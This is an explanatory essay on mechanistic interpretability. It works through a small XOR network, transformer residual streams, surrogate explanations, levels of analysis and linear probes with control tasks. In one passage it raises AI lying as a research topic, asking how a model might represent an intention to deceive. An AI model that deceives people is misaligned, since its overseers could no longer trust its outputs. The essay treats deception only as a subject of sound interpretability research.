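# Explaining what opaque machine learning models compute: decoding, translation and code-reading

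## What it means to say what a model computes

A machine learning model turns inputs into outputs using a rule that a computer has fitted to examples, rather than instructions that a programmer wrote. One model might take a photograph and return a label, while another takes some text and guesses the next word. The models that people find hardest to explain are neural networks, which compute their outputs through long chains of simple arithmetic. Anyone with a copy of the model can print every number in it and repeat every step, but may still not know how to describe what it is doing in terms that a person could use or check.

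Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained model in terms of its internal parts, which are the numbers it stores and the intermediate numbers it computes. Such an explanation identifies some of those parts and describes how they interact to turn an input into an output.

Researchers agree only roughly on what it means to say what a model computes. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the work as producing algorithms that humans can understand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, also require the researcher to change something inside the model and observe what follows, since a correlation between an internal number and some fact about the input does not establish that the model uses that number. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no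 shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". The lack of a shared definition matters more as demand for explanations grows. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models) now has a team working out what its own AI is doing, and whoever receives such a team's findings needs to know which kind of claim they are.

### Weights, activations and layers

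A neural network consists of units, also called neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a stored number, adds up the products and one more stored number (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. Small examples usually use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

A network's weights are its stored numbers, both multipliers and biases, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers its units produce while processing an input, and these change with the input. The input determines the first layer's activations, those determine the second layer's, and so on until the last layer gives the output. A network with three layers is the composed function f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))).

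*Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, explains that the layers between the input and the output are called "hidden" because the training examples specify what the output layer must produce but not what any other layer should do. Training usually starts from small random weights, then repeatedly measures the error on the examples and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. The hidden layers end up computing what they do because it reduced the error.

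Without the ReLU, every layer would only multiply and add, so two layers in a row would amount to a single layer with different weights, and the network could compute only weighted sums of its inputs. A weighted sum cannot do even some very simple tasks, such as "exclusive or" (XOR). This task takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. As x2 goes from 0 to 1, the output has to rise if x1 is 0 and fall if x1 is 1. A weighted sum multiplies x2 by the same number in both cases, so it cannot do both. The weighted sum with the least squared error returns 0.5 for every input.

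One hidden layer is enough to repair this. The running example is a network with three hidden units:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h3 = ReLU(x1)
- y = h1 − 2·h2 + 0·h3

The units h1 and h2, with their weights, come from the textbook chapter. The unit h3 is an addition, and the output gives it a weight of 0. Thirteen stored numbers make up the whole network: six multipliers and three biases going into the hidden layer, three multipliers and a bias of zero going into the output. For the input x1 = 1, x2 = 1, the pass runs as follows. The first hidden unit gives ReLU(2) = 2, the second gives ReLU(1) = 1, the third gives ReLU(1) = 1, and the output is 2 − 2·1 + 0·1 = 0. The four possible inputs give these values:

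| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 in the two middle rows, where one input is 1 and the other is 0, and 0 in the other two. The network therefore computes whether exactly one input is 1. A person chose these weights by hand, and the textbook warns that training would not usually find such simple ones, because other sets of weights work equally well and most of them are not whole numbers.

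### The transformer and its residual stream

Today's language models are much larger networks with a layout called the transformer. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the text. This vector, called the token's embedding, is the starting value of a running total that the model keeps at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

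Each layer adds to the total twice. If r is the residual stream as it enters the layer, then, leaving aside a rescaling step that most treatments also leave aside,

r′ = r + Attention(r)

r_next = r′ + MLP(r′)

The attention part moves information between positions. For every position it computes a "query" vector, a "key" vector and a "value" vector, each by multiplying the stream by a stored matrix. It compares each position's query with the keys at the positions that position can draw on, converts the results into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. A layer has several such "heads" side by side, each with its own matrices, and adds up their results. The MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") works on each position separately. Like the small network above, it computes weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, and then computes weighted sums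 again. After the final layer, the model converts the total into a score for every token that might come next.

The stream is a convenient place to look because at any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything that the attention parts and MLPs have added so far. The stream itself does no processing. Researchers say that a layer "reads" from it and "writes" to it, meaning that the layer multiplies the stream by a matrix to get its input and then adds its result back in. What one layer adds stays there for all later layers unless one of them subtracts it. Elhage and colleagues report that the vector at each position may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, and that GPT-3, a large model of the time, has 96 layers.

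### Why a fully visible model is still opaque

A "black box" here means any model whose operations a practitioner cannot easily interpret by inspecting it. Davies and Khakzar (2024) explicitly use the term this way in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, and on their account it covers all but the very simplest neural networks, even those with published weights. Sometimes the term is used more narrowly, for a model whose weights a company keeps private so that outsiders see only its outputs.

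*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that deep neural networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since every weight can be inspected. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare the researcher to a physicist who knows every particle and force exactly, can move each atom at will, measures without error and can repeat experiments perfectly. The researcher still lacks a description at a higher level than the individual multiplications, which would make it possible to predict and perhaps control the whole network.

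It is hard to say what a model computes partly because no description of its computation ever existed. A programmer has some plan in mind and names things in the source code, but training produces only weights. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios that developers cannot really design a model's specific behaviours and are instead "sort of growing it".

The numbers that training produces are also badly tangled. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* says that in an ordinary network each neuron connects to thousands of others and most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions (such neurons are called "polysemantic"). The residual stream is even more crowded, because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the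 neurons below outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one, and the stream has to carry their results to just as many neurons above. The stream's individual entries also have no special claim to mean anything, since one could rotate the whole space of vectors, adjust the matrices that read from and write to the stream to match, and have a model that behaves exactly as before with different numbers in every entry.

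*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) uses the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between algorithmic transparency (knowing the high-level rules a system follows), structural transparency (knowing how its parts carry out those rules) and runtime transparency (knowing what happened on a particular run). It argues that deep networks lack the first two, which seems right as a description of our starting point. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* makes the stronger claim that it is impossible to know which algorithm a deep network implements, because the algorithm develops on its own during training. But that only explains why nobody knows the algorithm at the outset. People may still be able to discover it afterwards, just as they can study the workings of a kidney that nobody designed. Elhage and colleagues partly did this for transformers with at most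 two layers and no MLPs, tracing the models' ability to pick up patterns from the text in front of them to particular attention heads. They also wrote that full reverse engineering of large models remained a very long way off, and the survey by Barez and colleagues, from November 2026, still opens by saying that we do not understand how neural networks work. The way large models are trained therefore doesn't make their algorithms unknowable, but nobody has yet disproved the stronger claim by fully working out what one of them computes.

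*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates "prediction opacity", our failure to understand the finished model, from "learning opacity", our failure to understand how training produced it. Understanding training better would probably help us understand the finished model, as the paper suggests, but we can ask what a network computes without knowing how it came to compute it, much as we can work out what a tool does without knowing who made it.

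### Function, procedure and meaning

Someone who asks "What does this model compute?" may want any of three different pieces of information, and much confusion comes from giving them the wrong one. The three can be distinguished in the example of a clerk who receives temperatures in Fahrenheit and returns them in Celsius. Given 68, the clerk subtracts 32, writes 36 on a scrap of paper, multiplies by 5/9 and returns 20.

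The clerk's input-output function pairs each Fahrenheit figure with its Celsius figure, whatever method the clerk uses. For the small network above, the function is the table without the hidden columns, and "exactly one of the two" describes it completely. A language model's function is too large to write out as a table, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts. The weights determine the function exactly, and anybody can run the model on any prompt. But testing always covers a finite sample, and claims about a large model's function ("it translates French", "it refuses dangerous requests") are generalisations from that sample.

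The procedure is the series of steps that leads from input to output. A second clerk might give the same answers by looking each figure up in a printed list. No test of answers within the list's range could distinguish the two clerks, but only the first could handle a temperature just beyond it. The same problem arises with neural networks. Barez and colleagues point to work showing that models with identical input-output behaviour may use radically different computations, with one relying on features that generalise and another on a brittle shortcut. For this reason, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts the function as a sufficient functional description of a language model but argues that interpretability also requires the underlying process.

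A model's procedure can always be described trivially, by listing every multiplication in the pass through the network. Davies and Khakzar observe that, without some interpretation, one can only point at the vectors and call them the representations, and point at the pass and call it the algorithm. A useful account of the procedure has to be coarser than that while staying true to the network. David Marr's levels of analysis, from neuroscience, are the standard way of saying how much coarser. Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to define what staying true to the network requires. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also closely match the model's activations, layer by layer. A copy of the network would be perfectly faithful in both senses but explain nothing, so they also require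 an explanation to compress what it explains in a way that helps someone understand it. Anyone who claims to have found a model's procedure therefore has to show both how closely the explanation matches the model and how much it compresses it, and compressing more tends to make the match worse.

We can also ask what a model's internal states stand for. The 36 on the clerk's scrap of paper stands for degrees Fahrenheit above the freezing point of water. A bystander could follow the procedure (subtract 32, multiply by 5/9) without learning that it concerns temperature, or know what the 36 means without knowing what the clerk will do with it next. Davies and Khakzar call the search for meanings "semantic interpretation" and the search for procedures "algorithmic interpretation". In practice, the two searches depend on each other because the operations to be described act on states that have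 meanings.

Meaning is the hardest of the three to define. Suppose the clerk also writes the time of day next to each figure. Anyone who found the note could recover the time from it, but the note plays no part in the answer, so most researchers would not want to say that the clerk's conversion "uses" the time. In the survey by Barez and colleagues, a feature, the field's usual word for a unit of meaning inside a model, by definition has to be causally relevant to some concept as well as predictive of it. The survey also allows that a model may have concepts for which people have no word. An internal state could then stand for something that we have no ready way to describe.

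### Decoding, translation and code-reading

People who try to work out what a network computes tend to borrow their picture of the task from an older field, and two of these fields use the word "code" in different senses. In one sense, a code is a cipher or a signal, such as Morse code or a neuron that "codes for" a property, as neuroscientists put it. Decoding it recovers the message or quantity it carried. In the other sense, code is a program, a list of operations that a machine carries out. One reads it to learn what it will do, not to recover a message. In a neural network, the activations are the natural candidates for code in the signal sense, and the weights for code in the program sense, so a promise to "crack the model's code" could refer to either of two quite different results.

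**Decoding** means recovering the value of a specified variable from a model's activations. The researcher first chooses the variable, such as the part of speech of each word in a sentence, and collects the model's activations on sentences where the answer is known. A small second model, called a probe, then learns to predict the answer from the activations. Given the activations for "The cat meows for dinner", it should return "determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun". The probe reads the model's internal state on one input and returns a value from a list that the researcher drew up.

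**Translation** means writing sentences in a human language that mean what an internal state means. It reads the same sort of material as decoding, but it produces text, and nobody has to choose the variable in advance. Andreas, Dragan and Klein set out the idea in *Translating Neuralese* (2017), where they translated the vectors that networks had learned to send one another while cooperating on a task. They counted a translation as good if it would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation as the original vector. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate the activations inside a large language model. One model puts an activation into words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the words alone. The two models are trained together and scored on how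 close the rebuilt activation is to the original (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*).

**Code-reading** means treating a model's weights as a program and recovering a readable version of it. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled program, which a machine can run but people can hardly read, and the researcher to an engineer who recovers something like the source code from it. Because the weights do not change with the input, a successful reading would cover every input, including those nobody has tried. The result is an algorithm, written in prose, mathematical notation or a programming language, that a person can follow step by step and a computer can run alongside the original.

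## Choosing the question and the kind of explanation

Decoding, translation and code-reading all start inside the model, which is not always the right place to start. A bank that has to tell an applicant why its model rejected her loan application needs a different explanation from an engineer who wants to know what the same model will output for applicants unlike any in its training data. Anyone giving or requesting an explanation therefore first has to decide what needs explaining and for whom.

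### What needs explaining, and for whom

An explanation may cover a single output or the whole model. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, uses this distinction to sort the methods of explainable AI ("XAI"), the wider field to which mechanistic interpretability belongs. A local explanation covers one prediction, usually by identifying the input features that affected it. A global explanation covers the function that the model computes over all its inputs. People easily confuse the two. A short credit history may explain why a model refused one applicant a loan, but that doesn't mean credit history explains most refusals.

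The audience matters just as much. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, focuses on the person affected by a decision, who needs to judge whether it was justified and perhaps to appeal. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, contrast explanations for non-specialists with explanations for theorists, who combine many experiments and revise their hypotheses as they go. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, treat a system as opaque to people who don't know about the parts that matter to their purpose, so the same model may be opaque to a regulator but not to its developer. The purpose also determines how precise an explanation must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a rough account may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical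 system requires a much more precise one.

### Marr's three levels

Even with the behaviour and the audience fixed, "How does it work?" is ambiguous. David Marr, a computational neuroscientist, proposed three levels for studying any information-processing system. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why that is the right problem. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn inputs into outputs. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

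*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the levels with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. At the algorithmic level, it might represent prices as decimal numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds nine. At the implementation level, it may use gears or a silicon chip. The small XOR network can be described at the same three levels. It computes whether exactly one input is 1. Its algorithm is to add the inputs and subtract twice any excess over 1. The units h1 and h2 and their weights implement this algorithm.

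Analysis at the computational level, which is easy to overlook in a neural network, can yield predictions before anyone inspects a weight. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Developers train a language model to predict the next token, so it should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood ought to be irrelevant. GPT-4, a model from 2023, fit this prediction when it had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

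He and colleagues use deception to show how one topic raises different research questions at the three levels. The computational question is what counts as lying for an AI system and which inputs lead to it. The algorithmic question is how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and how it combines them. The implementation question is which layers, units or attention heads hold those representations. In 2024, they thought that most work addressed the implementation level and that the computational level was relatively unexplored.

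Distinguishing levels can also settle disagreements. Researchers disagreed about whether small networks trained to do modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2) all learned the same thing. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the networks' circuits differ, but they share one solution at a more abstract level. The paper places that solution at Marr's computational level but calls it an algorithm in its title, so the boundary between those two levels is evidently not sharp. Researchers also differ on what belongs to the implementation level. Ku and colleagues include neurons and circuits, which makes the implementation of a large model mostly unknown. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include only the matrix multiplications and the hardware that runs them, and say that we already know essentially everything about that level. An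 "implementation-level" finding could therefore be about either.

The levels are still useful, partly because results at one level narrow the search at another. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that neuroscientists had long known where the brain processes speech, but understood what those areas did only after someone had worked out which computational steps speech processing would require.

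### Do the ordinary accounts of explanation fit?

Philosophers of science have debated since the 1940s what makes something an explanation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that machine learning researchers have been reinventing the concept, and that four familiar accounts fit neural networks as well as they fit anything else. Their example is a network that sorts mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and in clinical use it agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time.

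On the *deductive-nomological* account, explaining an event means deducing it from laws and particular facts. For the mammogram network, Erasmus and colleagues would list every weight, the rule that the most probable class becomes the output, and the pixel values of one image. The classification then follows by arithmetic. The *inductive-statistical* account requires only that the explanation make the event probable, so facts about the training procedure and the training images can explain why the network is usually right. A *causal-mechanical* explanation traces causal processes and where they interact, such as the signals passing between units. A *new mechanist* explanation describes the entities and activities that regularly produce the phenomenon, with no gaps between them. In the network, these would be the layers and what each does to its input.

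None of these accounts limits how complex an explanation can be. For example, a valid deduction stays valid if we replace one premise with a thousand that jointly entail it. Complexity does make an explanation harder to understand, but understanding also depends on the person. Erasmus and colleagues use the word "interpretation" only for turning an explanation that people can't follow into one they can. They think calls for "explainable" AI are mostly calls for interpretation in this sense.

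Páez replies that the list of weights doesn't meet the deductive account's own standard, because that account requires general laws and a trained model's weights are particular facts about one artefact. Páez also objects that all four accounts explain single events, so they don't help someone who wants the whole model explained. Both points seem to me only partly right, because a network's arithmetic applies to all its inputs, even if it is not a law of nature.

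Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many settings would perform equally well. This argument is weaker, because a developer who has the model's file can read the weights in use. In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya (2022) objected that Erasmus and colleagues had overlooked the unificationist account, on which explaining means giving a single account of many phenomena. Erasmus and Brunet replied that interpretability methods can themselves provide this unity.

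Ayonrinde and Jaburi want stricter standards for mechanistic explanations. Such an explanation must concern the model itself, without the prompts and tools that surround it in a finished product. It must also refer to things that really exist in the model, trace an unbroken causal chain from input to output, and be falsifiable. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper, adds criteria for choosing between explanations that meet these standards. The main ones are simplicity, fruitfulness and being "hard to vary", which means that the explanation would no longer account for the same facts if its details were changed.

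The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because both accept that a printout of a model's weights doesn't help people understand the model. Erasmus and colleagues call the printout an explanation that needs interpretation, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi would reject it because it compresses nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stricter standard is more useful to someone who has to judge an explanation, since the permissive one accepts every accurate printout.

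### Explaining a model from outside

The next decision is whether to look inside the model. Outsiders often can't, and some opaque models have no layers of activations to study. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees (flowcharts of yes-or-no questions) that vote on the output, and a boosted ensemble adds up the outputs of many small trees. Zerilli puts both in the middle of a scale of opacity because a person could inspect any piece of them but could not take in the whole at once. For these models and for neural networks, a researcher can fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the opaque model's behaviour and read the surrogate instead. If f is the opaque model, the researcher picks a readable function g that makes the squared difference (f(x) − g(x))² small on average.

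LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) approximates a model's behavior around a single input. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum of a few features to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The sum's coefficients indicate which features push the output up or down. Kästner and Crook credit LIME with helping people judge the quality of rival classifiers.

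The XOR network shows how local such a result can be. For decimal inputs, it returns x1 + x2 when the sum is between 0 and 1, and 2 − x1 − x2 when the sum is greater than 1. A linear surrogate fitted near (0.2, 0.3) would show that raising x1 raises the output, while one fitted near (0.8, 0.9) would show that raising x1 lowers it. Each surrogate matches the network exactly around the input where it was fitted, but is wrong around the other input.

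Rule extraction is meant to explain the whole model. The researcher runs the model on a large set of inputs, records its answers, and trains a decision tree or a short list of rules to predict those answers instead of the true ones. For the XOR network with inputs of 0 and 1, the result might be "if x1 is 0, return x2; otherwise return 1 − x2". This rule is right on all four inputs, but the network adds the inputs together and never branches on x1. A surrogate that computes the same function as the model can therefore still misdescribe the model's procedure.

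A surrogate can also be a formula. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, looks for the quantity on which a network bases a yes-or-no decision. Such a network usually computes a score f(x) and then squashes it into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that the score depends on the input only through some readable quantity g(x), so that f(x) = φ(g(x)), where φ is an unknown function that always rises or always falls. Differentiating gives

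∇f(x) = φ′(g(x)) ∇g(x)

At any given input, φ′ is a single number, so the two gradients lie along the same line however complicated φ is. Wetzel scales the network's gradients to length one and uses a genetic algorithm to search for a formula whose gradients match, repeatedly altering candidate formulas and selecting among them. In six experiments with known decision rules, this method recovered the exact form of four rules and a good approximation of the other two. Fitting formulas directly to the class labels recovered three. The gradient method needs a model whose score varies smoothly. A tree ensemble's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and only direct fitting would work.

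Wetzel's seventh experiment shows how direct fitting can go wrong. The data had four inputs, and the products x1x2 and x3x4 were either both above 1 (class A, say) or both below 1 (class B). The formula fitted to the labels used only x1x2, but the network's decision depended on x1x2 + x3x4. The table below shows an illustrative version, in which the model answers A when x1x2 + x3x4 is above 2 and the surrogate answers A when x1x2 is above 1.

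| Input (x1, x2, x3, x4) | x1x2 | x3x4 | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested: (2, 1, 1, 3) | 2 | 3 | A | A |
| Tested: (3, 1, 2, 1) | 3 | 2 | A | A |
| Tested: (0.5, 1, 1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | B | B |
| Tested: (0.2, 2, 0.5, 1) | 0.4 | 0.5 | B | B |
| New: (1.2, 1, 0.2, 1) | 1.2 | 0.2 | B | A |
| New: (0.5, 1, 4, 1) | 0.5 | 4 | A | B |

The surrogate agrees with the model on all four tested inputs and would agree on a million more of the same sort, because two numbers above 1 always add up to more than 2 and two numbers below 1 to less. It can fail when one product is above 1 and the other is below. Wetzel fitted the formula to the labels rather than to the network's answers, but a network that has learned the labels gives nearly the same answers, so fitting to those would leave the same choice of rules open.

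Changing one input slightly would have caught the error without a new kind of data. Raising x3 from 1 to 1.1 in the first row moves the model's score from 5 to 5.3 but leaves the surrogate's quantity at 2. The model's answer is still A, so this test requires access to the score. Trying every input is rarely possible, even for small models. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) point out in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* that a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions, which is too many to check.

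### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining black boxes in this way. "Explanations must be wrong," she wrote in 2019, in a passage that Páez quotes. If an explanation matched the model completely, she argued, we could keep the explanation and throw the model away. For high-stakes decisions, she advises using a readable model from the start.

The usual reply is that every science uses models that are strictly false to explain things. Physicists explain a pendulum's swing by ignoring friction, and a gas's pressure by treating its molecules as points. Páez holds that a surrogate likewise need only be "true enough" of its target, and that we should measure understanding by how successfully people can use the system. Zerilli compares automated decisions with human ones. We accept the explanation that a judge passed a light sentence because she believed the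 offender was remorseful, without asking for an account of her neurons. Zerilli argues that an explanation of an automated decision can often be adequate if it takes a similar form and tracks what the system does.

Physicists know roughly when a frictionless model of a pendulum will be inaccurate because they also have a theory of friction, but people who rely on a surrogate seldom know what it leaves out. Suppose that class A in the table means a loan, and that the surrogate matched the model on every case the bank tested. The bank uses the surrogate to advise an applicant whose two products are 0.5 and 0.2. She raises the first to 1.2, as advised, but the model again classifies her application as a refusal.

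Rudin's claim is too strong in one respect. "Exactly one of the two" is a completely accurate explanation of the XOR network's function, and it is much simpler than the network. Her practical point is that one could use the explanation instead of the network, and for some loan or medical data a readable model may do just as well as an opaque one. But nobody has a readable model that can do what a large language model does, so following her advice would mean not using large language models.

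Surrogates are also poor at explaining or predicting unexpected behavior. Kästner and Crook discuss CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights influential parts of the picture would highlight the label but wouldn't explain why it outweighed the apple. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

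### From finding information to finding a mechanism

A finding about a model's internal states can support claims that differ greatly in strength. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out these claims in a sequence, drawing on the experience of neuroscientists, who have long confused them.

The weakest claim is that some information is present, meaning that an observer could recover it from the activations. A stronger claim is that the model uses the information, and only an intervention that changes later computations in the expected way can support this claim. In the XOR network, an observer can recover x1 from h3, but h3 has no effect on the output. Large trained models can also carry information they don't use.

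Knowing that a part matters does not tell us what it does. Vilas and colleagues complain that many studies locate a component that affects the behaviour without saying what operation it performs. The effect of an intervention can also mislead, because the rest of the system reacts to it. When researchers disable attention heads in a language model, for example, later components partly compensate. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the role they think a part plays and work out what an intervention should and should not change. For example, if h2 corrects the total when both inputs are 1, holding it at zero should change the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2 and leave the other three outputs unchanged, and it does.

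The next claim is that several such roles fit together into an organisation. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, activity in a motor area on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. Each side might have sustained this activity alone, the two might have served as backups for each other, or each might have depended on the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but recovered soon after the silencing ended. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Evidently, either side could maintain the plan and use the connection between them to restore the other, which silencing one side alone would not have shown.

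The last claim is that the organisation persists across other conditions or models, which may not be true. A network that computes ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) also solves XOR, but it compares the inputs, whereas the earlier network adds them, so "add and correct" does not describe XOR networks in general. In larger models, Hu and colleagues cite work in which the algorithm stayed fairly stable across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. They don't intend the sequence as a checklist or a fixed order. A failure at the last step, for instance, may lead researchers to reconsider whether they should have been studying single neurons.

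Researchers use the main frameworks to answer different questions, and different evidence would count against each one. The last row of the table covers interchange interventions, in which a researcher replaces one of the model's internal states with the state it had on a different input.

| Framework | Question answered | Object read | Form of the answer | Test that could refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
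| Local surrogate (such as LIME) | Which features mattered for this output? | Outputs for inputs near one case | A short weighted sum | Change one feature slightly: the output moves differently from what its weight predicts |
| Rule extraction | Which rules reproduce the model's answers? | Outputs for many inputs | A decision tree or list of rules | Try new inputs: the rules and the model disagree |
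| Formula fitting | On what quantity does the decision depend? | Outputs or their gradients | An equation | Change the input while keeping the formula's value fixed: the decision changes |
| Decoding | Is this variable recoverable from the internal state? | Activations | A value of the chosen variable | Try new inputs: the probe does no better than guessing |
| Translation | What does this internal state mean? | Activations | Sentences | Rely on the sentences: they lead to false predictions about the state or the model's behaviour |
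| Code-reading | What algorithm do the weights carry out? | Weights | A readable program | Run both: the outputs or intermediate values differ |
| Interchange intervention | Do internal states play the roles that a proposed algorithm gives its variables? | Activations, before and after a swap | A matching of variables to internal states | Swap a state: the output differs from the algorithm's prediction |

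## Decoding information from internal states

Decoding is the easiest way to start studying a model's internals, because it needs only activations and the correct answers to predict from them. A researcher who suspects that a language model represents parts of speech, or whether a statement is true, trains a probe to predict that variable from the activations. The result is a score, usually accuracy, and the main difficulty is interpreting a high score.

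### How to build a probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, decoded parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their experiment followed the usual steps:

1. Choose a variable and list its possible values. Theirs was a word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags.
2. Collect labelled activations. The researcher runs the model on text that people have already tagged, saves each word's activation vector at one layer, and pairs it with the word's tag. Hewitt and Liang used 39,832 sentences.
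3. Fit a classifier to these pairs while leaving the model's own weights alone.
4. Test the classifier on sentences that played no part in the fitting.
5. Compare the score with controls, which give an idea of how well a probe would do if the activations told it nothing of interest.

The simplest classifier is the linear probe,

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the activation vector, W is a matrix with one row for each tag, and b holds one extra number per tag. Each row of W gives a weighted sum of the activations, which serves as the score for its tag. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each by the total. If the variable has only two values, a single row w is enough, and the answer depends on whether w·h + b is above or below zero. People often call w the probe's direction.

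The most basic control is to compare a probe's accuracy with that of a guess that ignores the activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to label named entities (people, places and the like) from the activations of BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. The probe was right 93.5% of the time, but giving every word the most common label would already have been right 86.1% of the time.

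### How powerful should the probe be?

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn the task instead of finding the answer in the activations. The XOR network from the first section is an extreme case. Its four inputs produce the hidden activations (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1), which do not lie in one plane. A linear probe on all three units can therefore reproduce any yes-or-no labelling of the four inputs, even a random one. There are also too few inputs to hold any out for testing the probe.

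Hewitt and Liang measured this capacity with control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its extra 0.1 points on the real task could easily have come from its greater ability to memorise.

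Shrinking the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training, did not reliably help. Accuracy and selectivity could also rank layers differently. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second-layer probes were more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer.

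This last point is also a weakness of the method. If a layer records which word it is processing, part of the success on random tags comes from the layer, not the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem when its prompt-based probing method scored 74.5% on random tags and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. Random labels control only for what they randomise, so the researcher has to decide what a probe might be exploiting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so the probes could have been exploiting position. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and another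 shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure.

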